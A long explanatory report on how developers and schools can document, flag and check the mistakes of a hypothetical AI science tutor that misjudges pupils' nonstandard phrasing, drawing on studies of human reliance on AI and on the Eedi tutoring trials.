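Teachers will find failures that no test covered, but they will report them only if reporting is quick. Khan Academy builds feedback and appeals into Khanmigo, and Oak has an email address for reports about Aila. The best place for a report button is next to the tutor's reply. The software can attach the question, the pupil's answer, the tutor's reply, the settings and the version, but not the pupil's name. The teacher then only has to write something like "This answer is right."

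A developer can use these reports to decide what to test, but not to estimate a failure rate, because a teacher may send ten about dialect and none about a language they can't read. If three teachers report that the tutor rejects "the water soaks away" as an explanation of drainage, the developer can collect similar answers and measure how often the tutor rejects them. The developer should then tell those teachers the result, or they will probably stop reporting.

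A dated change log lets a school see what has changed since it last read the statement.

| Date | Change to the tutor | Result | Change to the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2026 | None | First results for version 2.1 | First published |
| 12 October 2026 | Version 2.2 no longer insists on textbook terms | 5 of 60 new answers without the term wrong, down from 18 of 60. Nonstandard phrasing still 9 of 40 wrong | New version and test date on the entry for nonstandard phrasing |
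| 2 November 2026 | New unit on electricity | No results yet | Electricity added to "not tested" |

The developer should record retests that found no change, as in the second row. Otherwise a school can't tell an entry that still holds from one that nobody has checked since September. Old versions of the statement should stay online. If a parent asks in December why the tutor put their child on extra practice in early October, the school will need the version that applied then.

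### Reasons not to publish

A developer who knew about a weakness and kept quiet would probably be in a worse legal position than one who told schools how to avoid the harm, since the test results exist whether or not anyone publishes them. The developer's lawyers may still object to publishing a failure rate, because if the tutor misjudges a pupil and the parents complain, their lawyer could cite it as a written admission. A warning also may not protect a developer who could easily have fixed the problem. Where the law requires disclosure, the developer has no choice.

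Competition is a harder problem, because a developer who publishes "22 in 100" may lose a sale to one who has never run the test and advertises "accurate feedback for every learner". A study by Liang and colleagues is slightly encouraging. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately. But most of the people downloading the models weren't from schools, and a full card does more to help people use a model than to publicize its faults, so this doesn't show that admitting a weakness increases sales.

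Schools can do more to solve this problem themselves by asking all suppliers for the same table and counting blanks against them. A rule covering all suppliers would solve it more thoroughly. In England, the Department for Education has committed to consulting on a safety certification scheme for AI products, according to the University of Oxford. If certification required failure rates by condition, no developer would lose out by publishing first, but nothing announced so far suggests that the scheme will require them.

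Developers also don't need to worry about revealing how their product works. Mitchell and colleagues said that a model card shouldn't force a company to disclose proprietary training methods, and the science tutor's entry contains nothing that would help a rival copy the tutor. The developer can keep the test answers private, which helps stop anyone from training on them.

People may also misread an honest statement. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Sal Khan complains that when he said the first version of Khanmigo didn't improve learning as much as many people had hoped, some of them heard "AI tutoring failed". He still argues for being honest about what isn't working. A school could similarly misread the science tutor's entry and stop pupils who write in learner English from using the tutor at all. The comparison rate and the recommended action make that less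 likely because they show that the tutor judged 31 of the 40 answers correctly and that a teacher can check the rest.

Schools have reason to be cautious because the developer both chooses the tests and writes the limitations statement. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the quality of a model card depends on the integrity of the people who produce it, and they also recommended outside audits. A school could ask for the test method and run 20 of its own pupils' answers through the tutor, with their permission. That's too few to measure a failure rate precisely, but if the developer claims 2 failures in 100 and the school finds 6 in 20, it has good reason to ask for an explanation before it buys.

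## Getting the warning to teachers, and what it changes

A head of science may read the developer's limitations statement closely when choosing a tutor, but a teacher who later sees "not understood" beside a pupil's name has probably never opened it. To warn the teacher, the school can pass the statement on, somebody can train the teacher with examples of the tutor's mistakes, or the software can show a *flag*, which is a warning attached to one reply or one pupil's work while the tutor is in use.

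### Documents, training and flags

| Channel | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Document read before purchase | Gives failure rates, numbers of cases and untested conditions while the school can still choose another product | The reader often isn't the teacher, and months may pass before the information matters |
| Training with examples | Shows what a failure looks like and gives teachers practice at spotting one | Takes staff time, covers only a few conditions, misses new staff and dates with each version |
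| Flag on a reply | Points to a particular answer while the teacher is looking at it | Has room for about a sentence, depends on what the software can detect, and is sometimes wrong |

Only the document can stop a school from buying the wrong tutor, but its figures come from other schools' pupils. In a study reported by the University of Cambridge, AI gave the same degree class as human markers to 63% of essays at one university, 53% at another and 35% at a third. The researchers suspect that the range of grades explains the difference, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. A university that had seen only the 63% figure could have expected much closer agreement than it got.

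The channels also work better together. A flag that reads "The tutor often misjudges answers worded like this" will mean more to a teacher who has already seen three such misjudgements in training.

### How the software decides what to flag

The most direct way to warn teachers is to have software detect when the tutor is in a situation where it may be unreliable. To identify a language, the software compares the letters and words in an answer with samples of each language. Telugu script is unmistakable, and Polish is nearly as easy to identify from a sentence or two, so the software can flag languages in which the tutor is untested as well as those it handles poorly. Telugu mixed with English in Roman letters is harder to detect.

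To detect nonstandard phrasing, the developer can have teachers sort a few thousand answers and train a small program on the results, or give an LLM a definition and examples. Either would probably pick out "Them particles on top what's got the most energy" by its grammar. Both might miss "The quickest bits of water on top break loose", because its grammar is standard. In the earlier paired test, the tutor rejected 62% of correct answers like that one, so a detector based on grammar could miss the answers teachers most need to be warned about.

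The flag should describe the tutor's weakness, not the pupil's English. Pupils who write learner English may already have had trouble with software that assesses their wording. Syed cites research in which AI-text detectors wrongly classified non-native writers' work as AI-written more often than other writers' work. The flag should also be left out of the tutor's instructions, because when Tan and colleagues gave models information about a student's English, the models commented more on grammar and less on the argument.

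The software can instead flag anything for which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. It can estimate that confidence by reading the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose, asking the model how sure it is, or having it judge the same answer five times and checking whether the judgements agree. Nobody has to name a condition in advance, so this method can catch failures that no test covered.

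A model can be confident and wrong in the situations where it is weak. Suppose the science tutor's confidence averages 90% for every kind of answer. That is about right for standard English, where it judges 92% of answers correctly, but far too high for nonstandard phrasing, where it judges 77.5% correctly. Flagging answers when confidence falls below 80% might then catch hardly any of the misjudged ones. Syed also cites research showing that people are bad at noticing when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy, so teachers probably won't make up for this. The developer has to compare confidence with accuracy in each condition before basing a flag on confidence.

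Whatever the method, a flag is a reason to check an answer and doesn't settle whether the answer is wrong. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) gives similar advice on marking. The reliability of AI feedback depended on the type of evidence in a lab report, so the paper recommends using AI to show teachers where to concentrate and letting teachers decide what is correct.

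### What a flag's error rate means

Suppose the science tutor judges 1,000 answers, 100 of them in nonstandard phrasing. The detector correctly flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstandard phrasing | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Standard English | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detector is right about 80 of its 125 flags, or 64%, and it misses 20 cases. But "right" here only means that the answer is in nonstandard phrasing. The tutor judges most of those answers correctly. With error rates of 22.5% for nonstandard phrasing and 8% for standard English, the flagged answers contain

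80 × 0.225 + 45 × 0.08 ≈ 22 wrong judgements

A teacher who reads all 125 will find a mistake in about one of every six. That's still worth something, because 125 answers picked at random would contain only about 12. (The calculation assumes that the tutor does equally badly on the nonstandard answers the detector catches and on those it misses.)

The developer can make the detector stricter or looser. These are plausible results for the same 1,000 answers.

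| Setting | Nonstandard answers caught | Standard answers wrongly flagged | Total flags | Wrong judgements among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 5 | 55 | 12 (21%) |
| Middle | 80 | 45 | 125 | 22 (17%) |
| Loose | 95 | 200 | 295 | 37 (13%) |

The loose setting catches nearly every nonstandard answer, but the teacher has to read 295 answers, and mistakes are not much more common among them than among all 1,000, where the rate is 9%.

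How often the flags are right also depends on how many of a school's answers are nonstandard. At the middle setting, the detector catches 80% of nonstandard answers and wrongly flags 5% of standard ones. If 400 of a school's 1,000 answers are nonstandard, it flags 320 of them and 30 standard ones, so 91% of the flags are right. If only ten are nonstandard, it flags eight of them and about 50 standard ones, so 14% are right, and teachers would soon conclude that the flag is usually wrong. The developer should therefore publish the 80% and the 5% as well as the 64%, so that each school can estimate its own figure.

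A better way to reduce the number of flags is to flag only the judgements likely to do harm. In the last test, eight of the tutor's nine mistakes on nonstandard answers were rejections of correct science. Suppose the tutor rejected 50 of the 125 flagged answers. If the software flagged only those rejections, the teacher would read 50 answers and find at least 16 mistakes, or about one in three.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model

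The software can also send a doubtful case to someone better able to judge it. For a conversation in Telugu, that might be a Telugu-speaking teacher at another school. This is probably the most reliable option, but the pupil has to wait, and the authority may have only one such teacher.

A stronger model can reply in seconds, although it costs more. Xu (2026), in *FairTutor*, tested a system that uses the expensive model only when a cheap one seems to have failed. It works like this:

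1. The cheap model, Qwen3-8B, analyses the pupil's question, plans how to teach it and writes a reply.
2. The same cheap model scores the reply from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Correctness counts for 30% of the total, clarity and step-by-step support for 20% each, and the rest covers matters such as giving away the answer.
3. If the score is at least 4.0 (4.2 for hard or risky questions) and nothing important has failed, the pupil gets the reply.
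4. If the score is at least 3.5 but not good enough, the cheap model rewrites the reply and scores it again.
5. If the reply is wrong, unsafe or still too weak, the expensive model, GPT-5, answers instead.

On 50 invented questions, the system passed 18% to GPT-5.

| System | Average quality, out of 5 | Cost compared with GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 4.400 | 0.8% |
| FairTutor | 4.760 | 28.4% |
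| GPT-5 alone | 4.874 | 100% |

FairTutor's quality score was 97.1% of GPT-5's, measured from the scale's minimum of 1, and it cost 71.6% less. These results are preliminary. Each question got a single reply, with no further conversation, and GPT-5 graded the final replies, including its own. When Xu had another model regrade them, the systems ranked in the same order, but the two sets of scores agreed only moderately.

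Step 2 can fail for a tutor with a weak condition, because the cheap model marks its own replies. Like any LLM judge that shares the tutor's weakness, it may give a high score to a reply that wrongly rejects a pupil's answer, and so never call GPT-5. Xu studied the gap between pupils with cheap and expensive services, and left differences between groups of pupils to later work. A developer who wants to use this design for learner English would first have to check how many misjudged answers it passes on to GPT-5.

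### Whether people learn an AI's weak spots

Teachers may not need a warning if they can work out from experience where the tutor fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested something similar with a game. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and the player either accepted its verdict or pressed a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players weren't told where Marvin failed, but learned after each choice whether it had been a good one. Twenty-five online workers played each version of the game.

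When Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else, players gradually learned to override it. They did worse when the rule for its failures had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles". In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share of players who made the right choice stayed close to 50%, even after many rounds.

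The science tutor's weakness is much harder to spot than that, at 22.5% against 8%, and teachers don't get a score after each judgement, so most probably won't discover it for themselves.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people directly about an AI's weak spots. In their study, 225 online workers spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked without an AI, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a warning on ten of their 30 items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The AI was right on 95% of the items without warnings, but on only 40% or 20% of the items with warnings.

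People with both the AI and the warnings did better than people without AI on the review and bird tasks, but not on the satellite image task, where people scored about 90% unaided. People with both were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without warnings.

The AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell them apart without the AI, did worse when they saw its answers, and recovered when they were warned. With the fake reviews, the warnings made no significant difference on the reviews that carried them. A review is either real or fake, so when the AI is right only 20% of the time, always choosing the opposite answer would be right 80% of the time. Participants evidently didn't do this consistently. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to override the AI, even when they knew it was probably wrong.

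A science teacher who sees the "quickest bits" answer can judge it directly, much like the people looking at woodpeckers. A teacher who can't read Telugu is closer to the people judging reviews.

### Training compared with live advice

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, compared training against advice on individual items, with about 50 people in each group. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs with an AI's help. In each lesson, the person judged a photograph and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a rule for when to rely on the AI in similar cases and saw more examples. Afterwards they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

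| Traffic lights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% |
| With the AI | 77.2% |
| With the AI, after training | 82.6% |
| With the AI and live advice | 81.4% |
| With the AI, after training, plus live advice | 79.9% |

Only the training without live advice gave a significant improvement over the AI by itself. Everyone who used the AI had read a card listing its accuracy on different kinds of image, such as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights. The card is much like a limitations statement, and people who had only the card and the AI did no better than people working alone. This suggests that a page of figures isn't enough by itself, though it doesn't prove that the card was useless, because no group used the AI without it.

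Examples without an explanation may not be enough either. A shorter training course, which gave feedback on examples but no written rules, reached 80.4%, which was not a significant improvement. This course also chose its examples by a different method. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, only half of the participants, after studying examples, could correctly describe where the AI failed.

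The results were less encouraging when people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Training made no difference to accuracy, which was 74.4% with it and 75.0% without. With live advice alone, accuracy was 69.8% and people took about six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests), but there is no sign that the advice helped. The researchers suggest that training added little partly because people could sometimes read in GPT-3.5's explanations that it couldn't answer.

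Live advice on whether to trust an AI is the closest thing to a flag in these experiments, so a developer shouldn't assume that accurate flags help without testing them in their own trial.

Knowing a weakness can also help people avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers made an AI fail under certain conditions, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this used their own units to lure enemies out of that corner. Similarly, a teacher who knows that the tutor mishears a pupil's speech can have the pupil type instead.

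### Whether general cautions work

The evidence on general cautions is mixed. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high-school seniors a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text didn't reduce that rate.

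*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) had a better result. Participants classified samples with the help of a biased AI, and a warning that it could make mistakes reduced how much of its bias they picked up. Of those who got the warning, 93% later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the two groups' average estimates of how often the AI was wrong, 24.4% and 20.5%, weren't significantly different. The warning seems to have made people more alert without giving them a better idea of the error rate.

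The tasks may explain the difference. Someone looking at a sample can check the AI's answer against it, but a student who can't solve a puzzle gains little from knowing that ChatGPT might be wrong.

There is also a risk that teachers will repeat the tutor's errors when they mark work without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports related experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making more of the same errors after it was taken away. Similarly, a teacher who spends a year accepting the tutor's rejections of dialect answers could go on to reject such answers when marking a paper test. Nobody appears to have tested this with teachers.

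### Experiments with teachers and tutors

More recent studies have used people who teach, but they mostly measure how teachers respond to AI errors without a specific warning.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to decide whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. An AI that was right on 80% of the items gave its verdict on some of them. The table shows how often people were wrong.

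| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI verdict | Others, no AI | Others, with AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| When the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| All items | 30.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.8% |

*Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. The tutors over-relied less than the others but under-relied more, so the AI hardly changed their overall accuracy. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have left them wrong on only 20% of the items. This is evidence against the assumption that adding an expert always makes an AI safer.

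When the AI also gave written reasons for its verdicts, the tutors' error rate rose to 75.0% on its wrong verdicts and fell to 15.6% on its correct ones. They took about ten seconds per item instead of six. The reasons made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right, so an AI tutor that explains why it rejected an answer could make a wrong rejection harder to catch.

The largest experiment with schoolteachers is reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). More than 1,300 teachers in Greece reviewed the same pupils' work with a deliberately wrong mark, which the researchers attributed either to AI or to another teacher. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from the fair one.

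The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when a mark was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger if teachers thought the mark came from AI. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The 22% amounts to only 0.30 marks, on top of a gap of 1.38 when the harsh mark supposedly came from a teacher, according to Silicon Canals. But it is still a concern for the science tutor, which also usually marks too harshly.

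Teachers who have tried AI marking tend to describe themselves as more sceptical than this. In a pilot reported in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers didn't treat the AI's scores as final and valued its comments more. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) found that secondary teachers kept the final say, and that pupils challenged scores, especially when a low score came with a positive comment.

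These accounts are consistent with the Greek result. The Greek teachers also had the final say and still left part of the error uncorrected. Teachers can easily notice when a mark and a comment don't match, but they have no such clue when a tutor consistently rejects a correct answer.

None of these experiments warned teachers about a specific weakness. Published experiments on how teachers respond to uncertainty messages are also hard to find. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) includes among its questions for future projects how simple, low-cost interventions affect teachers' use of AI. Two registered experiments come somewhat closer. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* compares marking without AI, with an AI-suggested grade, and with a suggested grade and a short explanation. *Teacher Biases and AI* gives some teachers an assistant that is systematically harsh. Neither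 plan mentions telling teachers which kinds of answer the AI misjudges.

So far, the evidence for specific warnings comes mainly from online workers who spent a short session on birds, reviews and traffic lights. Warnings could work better or worse for teachers. Teachers know their subject and their pupils, which should help them act on a warning, but they are also busier and use the tutor for months. The AIs in the experiments also had far worse weak spots than the science tutor. One was wrong about woodpeckers 80% of the time, which gave people a strong reason to override it. The science tutor is wrong 22.5% of the time in its weak spot, so teachers have less reason to override it.

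The finding most likely to apply to teachers is that a warning helps only people who can judge the answer themselves. The size of the benefit will probably differ. A developer could measure it cheaply by giving warnings to half of the teachers in a pilot and comparing how many of the tutor's mistakes each group corrects.

### Warnings that teachers stop reading

People who keep seeing the same alert start to ignore it. Cabrera and colleagues call this alert fatigue, citing earlier research, and recommend warning only about problems that are common or serious. In their own experiment, a third of the items carried a warning, and accuracy rose over the session in two of the three tasks. But each person saw only ten warnings, so the experiment is weak evidence about a teacher who sees 125 a week.

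Teachers can reasonably tire of flags. At the middle setting, five of every six flags are on answers that the tutor judged correctly. If reading one takes 30 seconds, a teacher spends about an hour on 125 flags and finds 22 mistakes. Even MagicSchool's analysts, whose job was to check alerts, lost time to false alarms.

The developer can cut the repetition without hiding the problem. If one pupil's answers trigger 12 flags about the same kind of wording, the software can show a single notice with links to all 12. It can also hold back flags on practice questions that don't affect the weekly summary. It should record how often teachers open a flag and how often they then change the judgement. If teachers open fewer flags each week, they may be getting tired of them or have learned that most are wrong. How often they change the judgement after opening a flag helps to distinguish the two.

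### Replies without a flag

A teacher who sees flags on some replies may assume that the rest are safe. In the worked example, the 875 unflagged answers contain

20 × 0.225 + 855 × 0.08 ≈ 73 wrong judgements

More than three-quarters of the tutor's mistakes are in unflagged answers. These have a lower error rate than flagged answers, about 8%, but there are seven times as many of them.

Some evidence suggests that people do relax in this way. Cabrera and colleagues found that people given warnings relied more on the AI for items that had no warning. This helped in their experiment because the AI was right on 95% of those items. It would help less with the science tutor, and not at all if the developer had missed a weak condition.

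Dey et al. found a similar pattern among pupils using AI feedback to revise their science writing. When the AI wrongly flagged something as missing, pupils acted on nearly all of the feedback, but when it wrongly reported no problem, they made the needed change in under a quarter of cases.

A developer should therefore never mark unflagged replies with a green tick or the word "checked". The page that explains the flags can say that about 8 in 100 unflagged judgements are also wrong. The software can add ten random unflagged replies to the list the teacher reviews each week. More often than not, at least one of the ten will contain a mistake. The teacher will then see that a missing flag doesn't guarantee a correct reply, and the developer may discover a condition that nobody has tested.

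## What teachers should do with a warning

Suppose a science teacher plans to use the hypothetical science tutor with a Year 9 class of 30. According to the limitations statement, the tutor misjudges about 22 in 100 typed answers written in dialect, learner English or other nonstandard phrasing, compared with 8 in 100 of those in standard English. The teacher has to work out which pupils this affects, how those pupils should use the tutor and which of its judgements to check.

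### Matching the statement to the class

The teacher should first check that the statement covers the version of the tutor the class will use. If the tutor has changed since the test, the change log should show whether the developer has retested it. Without a retest, the figures are only a rough guide.

Next, the teacher compares a recent piece of each pupil's writing with the situations in the statement, instead of relying on the school's list of English learners. In this class, five pupils usually write in ways that match the warning, and the other 25 mostly write standard English.

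Some pupils won't match any entry in the statement. If a pupil with dyslexia spells words as they sound and the statement doesn't mention spelling, the teacher should assume that nobody has tested the tutor with this kind of spelling and ask the developer about it.

### Trying 20 past answers

Before the class uses the tutor, the teacher can try it on 20 short answers that the five pupils wrote last term, four from each, with permission and without names. Most of the answers should be correct, because the tutor's usual mistake is to reject correct science, but a few should be wrong. The teacher marks the science before entering the answers, since an AI's verdict can sway the person checking it. The teacher then enters each answer in a new conversation, with the settings the class will use.

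The table shows how likely different results are if the tutor's true error rate on these pupils' answers is 8%, the rate for standard English, or 22.5%, the rate in the developer's test.

| Errors in 20 answers | If the true rate is 8% | If the true rate is 22.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 1% |
| 1 or 2 | 60% | 13% |
| 3 to 8 | 21% | 84% |
| 9 or more | Almost never | 2% |

A trial this small can't measure the error rate. Exactly three errors would be about as likely at 8% as at 22.5%. (Because each pupil wrote four of the answers, real results will also vary more than the table suggests.)

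If the tutor makes nine or more errors in the trial, however, it is probably doing much worse with these pupils than the developer reported, and the teacher should contact the developer before these pupils use it.

It also shows what the mistakes look like. Suppose the tutor misjudges five of the 20 answers, and all five are correct but use "bits" or "stuff" instead of "particles". That fits the warning, so the teacher keeps following it and now knows what kind of answer to look for.

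### Choosing how each pupil uses the tutor

A warning doesn't have to mean that a pupil stops using the tutor. The teacher has four options.

| Option | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Tests found few errors, and a mistake would do little harm | Typed answers in standard English |
| Use with review | The tutor is weak here, but the teacher can judge the answers | Typed answers in learner English |
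| Practice only, with no marks | Nobody has tested the tutor here, or nobody has time to check it | Typed answers in Polish |
| Another form of help | The tutor often fails and nobody at the school can catch it | Typed answers that mix Telugu and English, with no Telugu speaker on the staff |

In "use with review", the teacher reads the pupil's own answer before acting on a "not understood" judgement. In "practice only", the tutor still explains and gives hints, but its judgements aren't used to decide marks or teaching groups, or included in the weekly summary. If the software can't leave the judgements out of the summary, the teacher has to ignore them and make sure colleagues do too.

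Ungraded practice can still do harm, because a pupil who is repeatedly told that correct answers are wrong may start to believe it. The teacher should tell pupils that the tutor sometimes misreads answers, and ask them to put a star beside any rejected answer they think was right. This won't help a quiet pupil who assumes the computer is right, so somebody should read that pupil's answers or give the pupil another form of help.

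The choice should depend on the task as well as the pupil. A teacher might let a pupil use the tutor normally for explanations but review its judgments of that pupil's short answers.

A teacher's response to a warning may also have to change if the tutor keeps working on the wrong problem. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes a girl using Amira, an AI reading tutor. When she stumbled over "usually", Amira prompted her to repeat the word and spend time defining it. Her mother, Wendy Graham, could tell that she knew the meaning but hadn't decoded the letters. A teacher who saw only that the girl had trouble with "usually" might also have given her vocabulary work.

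### Checking a week's answers

Each of the 30 pupils answers four questions a week, which makes 120 answers. The five pupils covered by the warning write 20 of them.

| Answers | Number | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstandard phrasing | 20 | 22.5% | 4.5 |
| Standard English | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| All | 120 | 10.4% | 12.5 |

If the teacher reads the 20 nonstandard answers, they will find 4.5 errors on average. If they read 20 chosen at random from all 120, they would find about two. Either takes ten minutes at 30 seconds an answer, so the warning roughly doubles the number of errors the teacher finds in that time.

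But the other 100 answers contain about eight errors, nearly two-thirds of the total, so some of those answers need checking too. Ten chosen at random would take another five minutes to check and would contain 0.8 errors on average.

Reading these answers corrects very few mistakes in any one week and is mainly useful for checking the statement. Over six weeks the teacher reads 60 of them and should find about five errors if the statement is accurate. If there are 12, the tutor may have changed, or this class may have run into a weakness that nobody has listed.

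The ten answers should include some that the tutor accepted. Pupils may complain when it rejects a correct answer, but have no reason to when it accepts a wrong one.

The teacher also has to be careful about drawing conclusions from a single judgement. If a pupil writes four answers in nonstandard English, the tutor has a 64% chance of misjudging at least one (1 − 0.775⁴), compared with 28% for a pupil who writes standard English. Before giving either pupil extra work or moving them to another group, the teacher should ask them to explain the idea aloud or set one more question on paper.

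### Putting a mistake right

Suppose the teacher finds that the tutor has rejected "The quickest bits of water on top break loose and drift off, a few at a time." The science is right, so the teacher should:

1. **Correct the record.** Overrule the judgement, then look for anything that followed from it. The tutor may have set extra practice or entered "not understood" in the weekly summary, and changing the judgement may not undo either.
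2. **Tell the pupil.** The teacher might say, "Your explanation was right and the tutor misread it. Scientists call this evaporation." It's best to do this soon, and to read the rest of the conversation first, because the pupil may have given up a correct idea to satisfy the tutor.
3. **Tell the developer.** Use the report button if there is one. Otherwise, send the exchange and the version number, without the pupil's name.
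4. **Add it to a tally.** "20 read, 5 wrong" is enough.

After six weeks, the teacher will have read 120 nonstandard answers and, if the developer's figure is right, found about 27 errors. If the teacher has found 50, the figure is far too low for this class, and the school should ask for a new test. If the teacher has found only eight, the tutor handles these pupils about as well as it handles everyone else, and the teacher can check fewer of these pupils' answers.

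### What the Eedi trials show about human review

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports in detail what happened when people reviewed an AI tutor's work. For seven weeks in 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools answered multiple-choice maths questions on the Eedi platform. After a wrong answer, 91 of the pupils got a pre-written hint, and the other 74 went into a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching. A human tutor read every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it, and could approve, edit or replace it. All 17 human tutors were qualified teachers.

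| Help after a wrong answer | Got the same question right next | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human review | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM with review did at least as well as human tutors alone. Its estimated advantage on the next topic was 5.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no advantage.

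The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no edits or a change of one or two characters, nearly always to an emoji. (An earlier Eedi press release gave the figure as 82.3%.) Their other edits seldom corrected factual errors. Changes of pace made up 44.3% of edits, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience, and changes of tone made up 19.5%. A teacher who reviews an AI tutor only for accuracy would therefore miss much of what these tutors fixed.

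The count of five factual errors may be too low, because it comes from a review of only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or replaced. It leaves out any errors that tutors missed in the 2,691 drafts they approved unchanged.

LearnLM's task in the trial was also easier than the science tutor's. It received the question, the pupil's wrong choice and the misconception behind that choice, so it had less need to infer the pupil's understanding from their wording. The main results combine all pupils, so they don't show whether review worked equally well for those still learning English.

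Few schools could copy this kind of review. If the 74 pupils each used the platform for an hour a week, LearnLM drafted about seven messages per pupil per hour. For a class of 30, that would mean reviewing about 210 messages an hour, or one every 17 seconds. The real figure would be higher, because human tutors handled some of the chats alone.

Whenever pupils used LearnLM in the trial, a human tutor read every message. The results therefore can't show that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", although *Research Notes*, a summary from Stanford University, takes them as a sign that it can.

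According to KRDO, Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, suggests having the AI teach pupils first and a person step in when a pupil derails the conversation or has a misconception that the AI can't correct. This would save a lot of time and should catch conversations that have obviously gone wrong. But when the science tutor rejects a correct answer and the pupil politely accepts the correction, nothing looks wrong, so someone would still have to read a sample of the conversations in which nobody stepped in.

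Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in 2026. Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, registered a plan for about 1,200 pupils in Years 8 to 10, and Eedi's *Launched* gives the number at the start as 1,525, in ten schools. Each pupil stays in one of four groups:

- videos and practice questions
- an AI tutor with information about the current question and misconception
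- the same AI tutor with the pupil's past results and misconceptions as well
- a human tutor alone.

The main measure is a standardised maths test, which should measure lasting learning better than the next question on the platform does. Eedi promised results in summer 2026, but none seem to have appeared yet. The results won't show how the AI performs without supervision, because tutors again review every message.

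The trial might also miss a small benefit from the extra information about pupils, so a result of "no difference" would not rule one out. With 1,200 pupils, it had a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference between the two AI groups of 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are).

### The study that Tes reported

Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (1 December 2026) reported a study in which an AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers also warned that the evidence on AI tutors was "lacking", despite the government's plans for disadvantaged pupils. The study is very probably the one in Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published the same day. It found that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one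 human tuition.

A teacher with a limitations statement should know that a tutor can be mostly accurate and still give weak feedback. The science tutor's error rates of 22 in 100 and 8 in 100 count only wrong judgements, so a teacher who opens an answer to check the judgement should also read the tutor's comment. "Correct, well done" is an accurate reply to "The quickest bits break loose", but it doesn't teach the pupil the word "evaporation".

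The University of Cambridge's Faculty of Education published a different study of AI maths tutoring that week, which used Khanmigo Lite. It is more informative about what pupils might lose if a school takes an AI tutor away.

### Do warnings give teachers the developer's work?

Reading 30 answers a week from one class takes 15 minutes, so a teacher who uses the tutor with five classes would spend an hour and a quarter. If 400 teachers each use it with one class, together they spend 100 hours a week checking for a fault that the developer might be able to repair once, and the developer saves money by leaving the work to them.

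Looking for software errors gives teachers some extra reading, because they would choose different answers to read if they were planning a lesson. A developer could argue, with some justification, that teachers ought to read pupils' work anyway and that only they know how a pupil usually writes. But keeping quiet about the weakness wouldn't reduce the work, because teachers would still have to check answers and would find fewer errors.

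The objection is a good argument against leaving a warning in place for years, but not against giving one. A school can ask the developer for a date by which it will fix the problem or report on progress. It can also limit checking time, for example to 15 minutes per class per week. If the warnings require more checking than that, the pupils concerned use the tutor only for practice. If the checking takes longer than the tutor saves, the school should stop using the tutor for that task.

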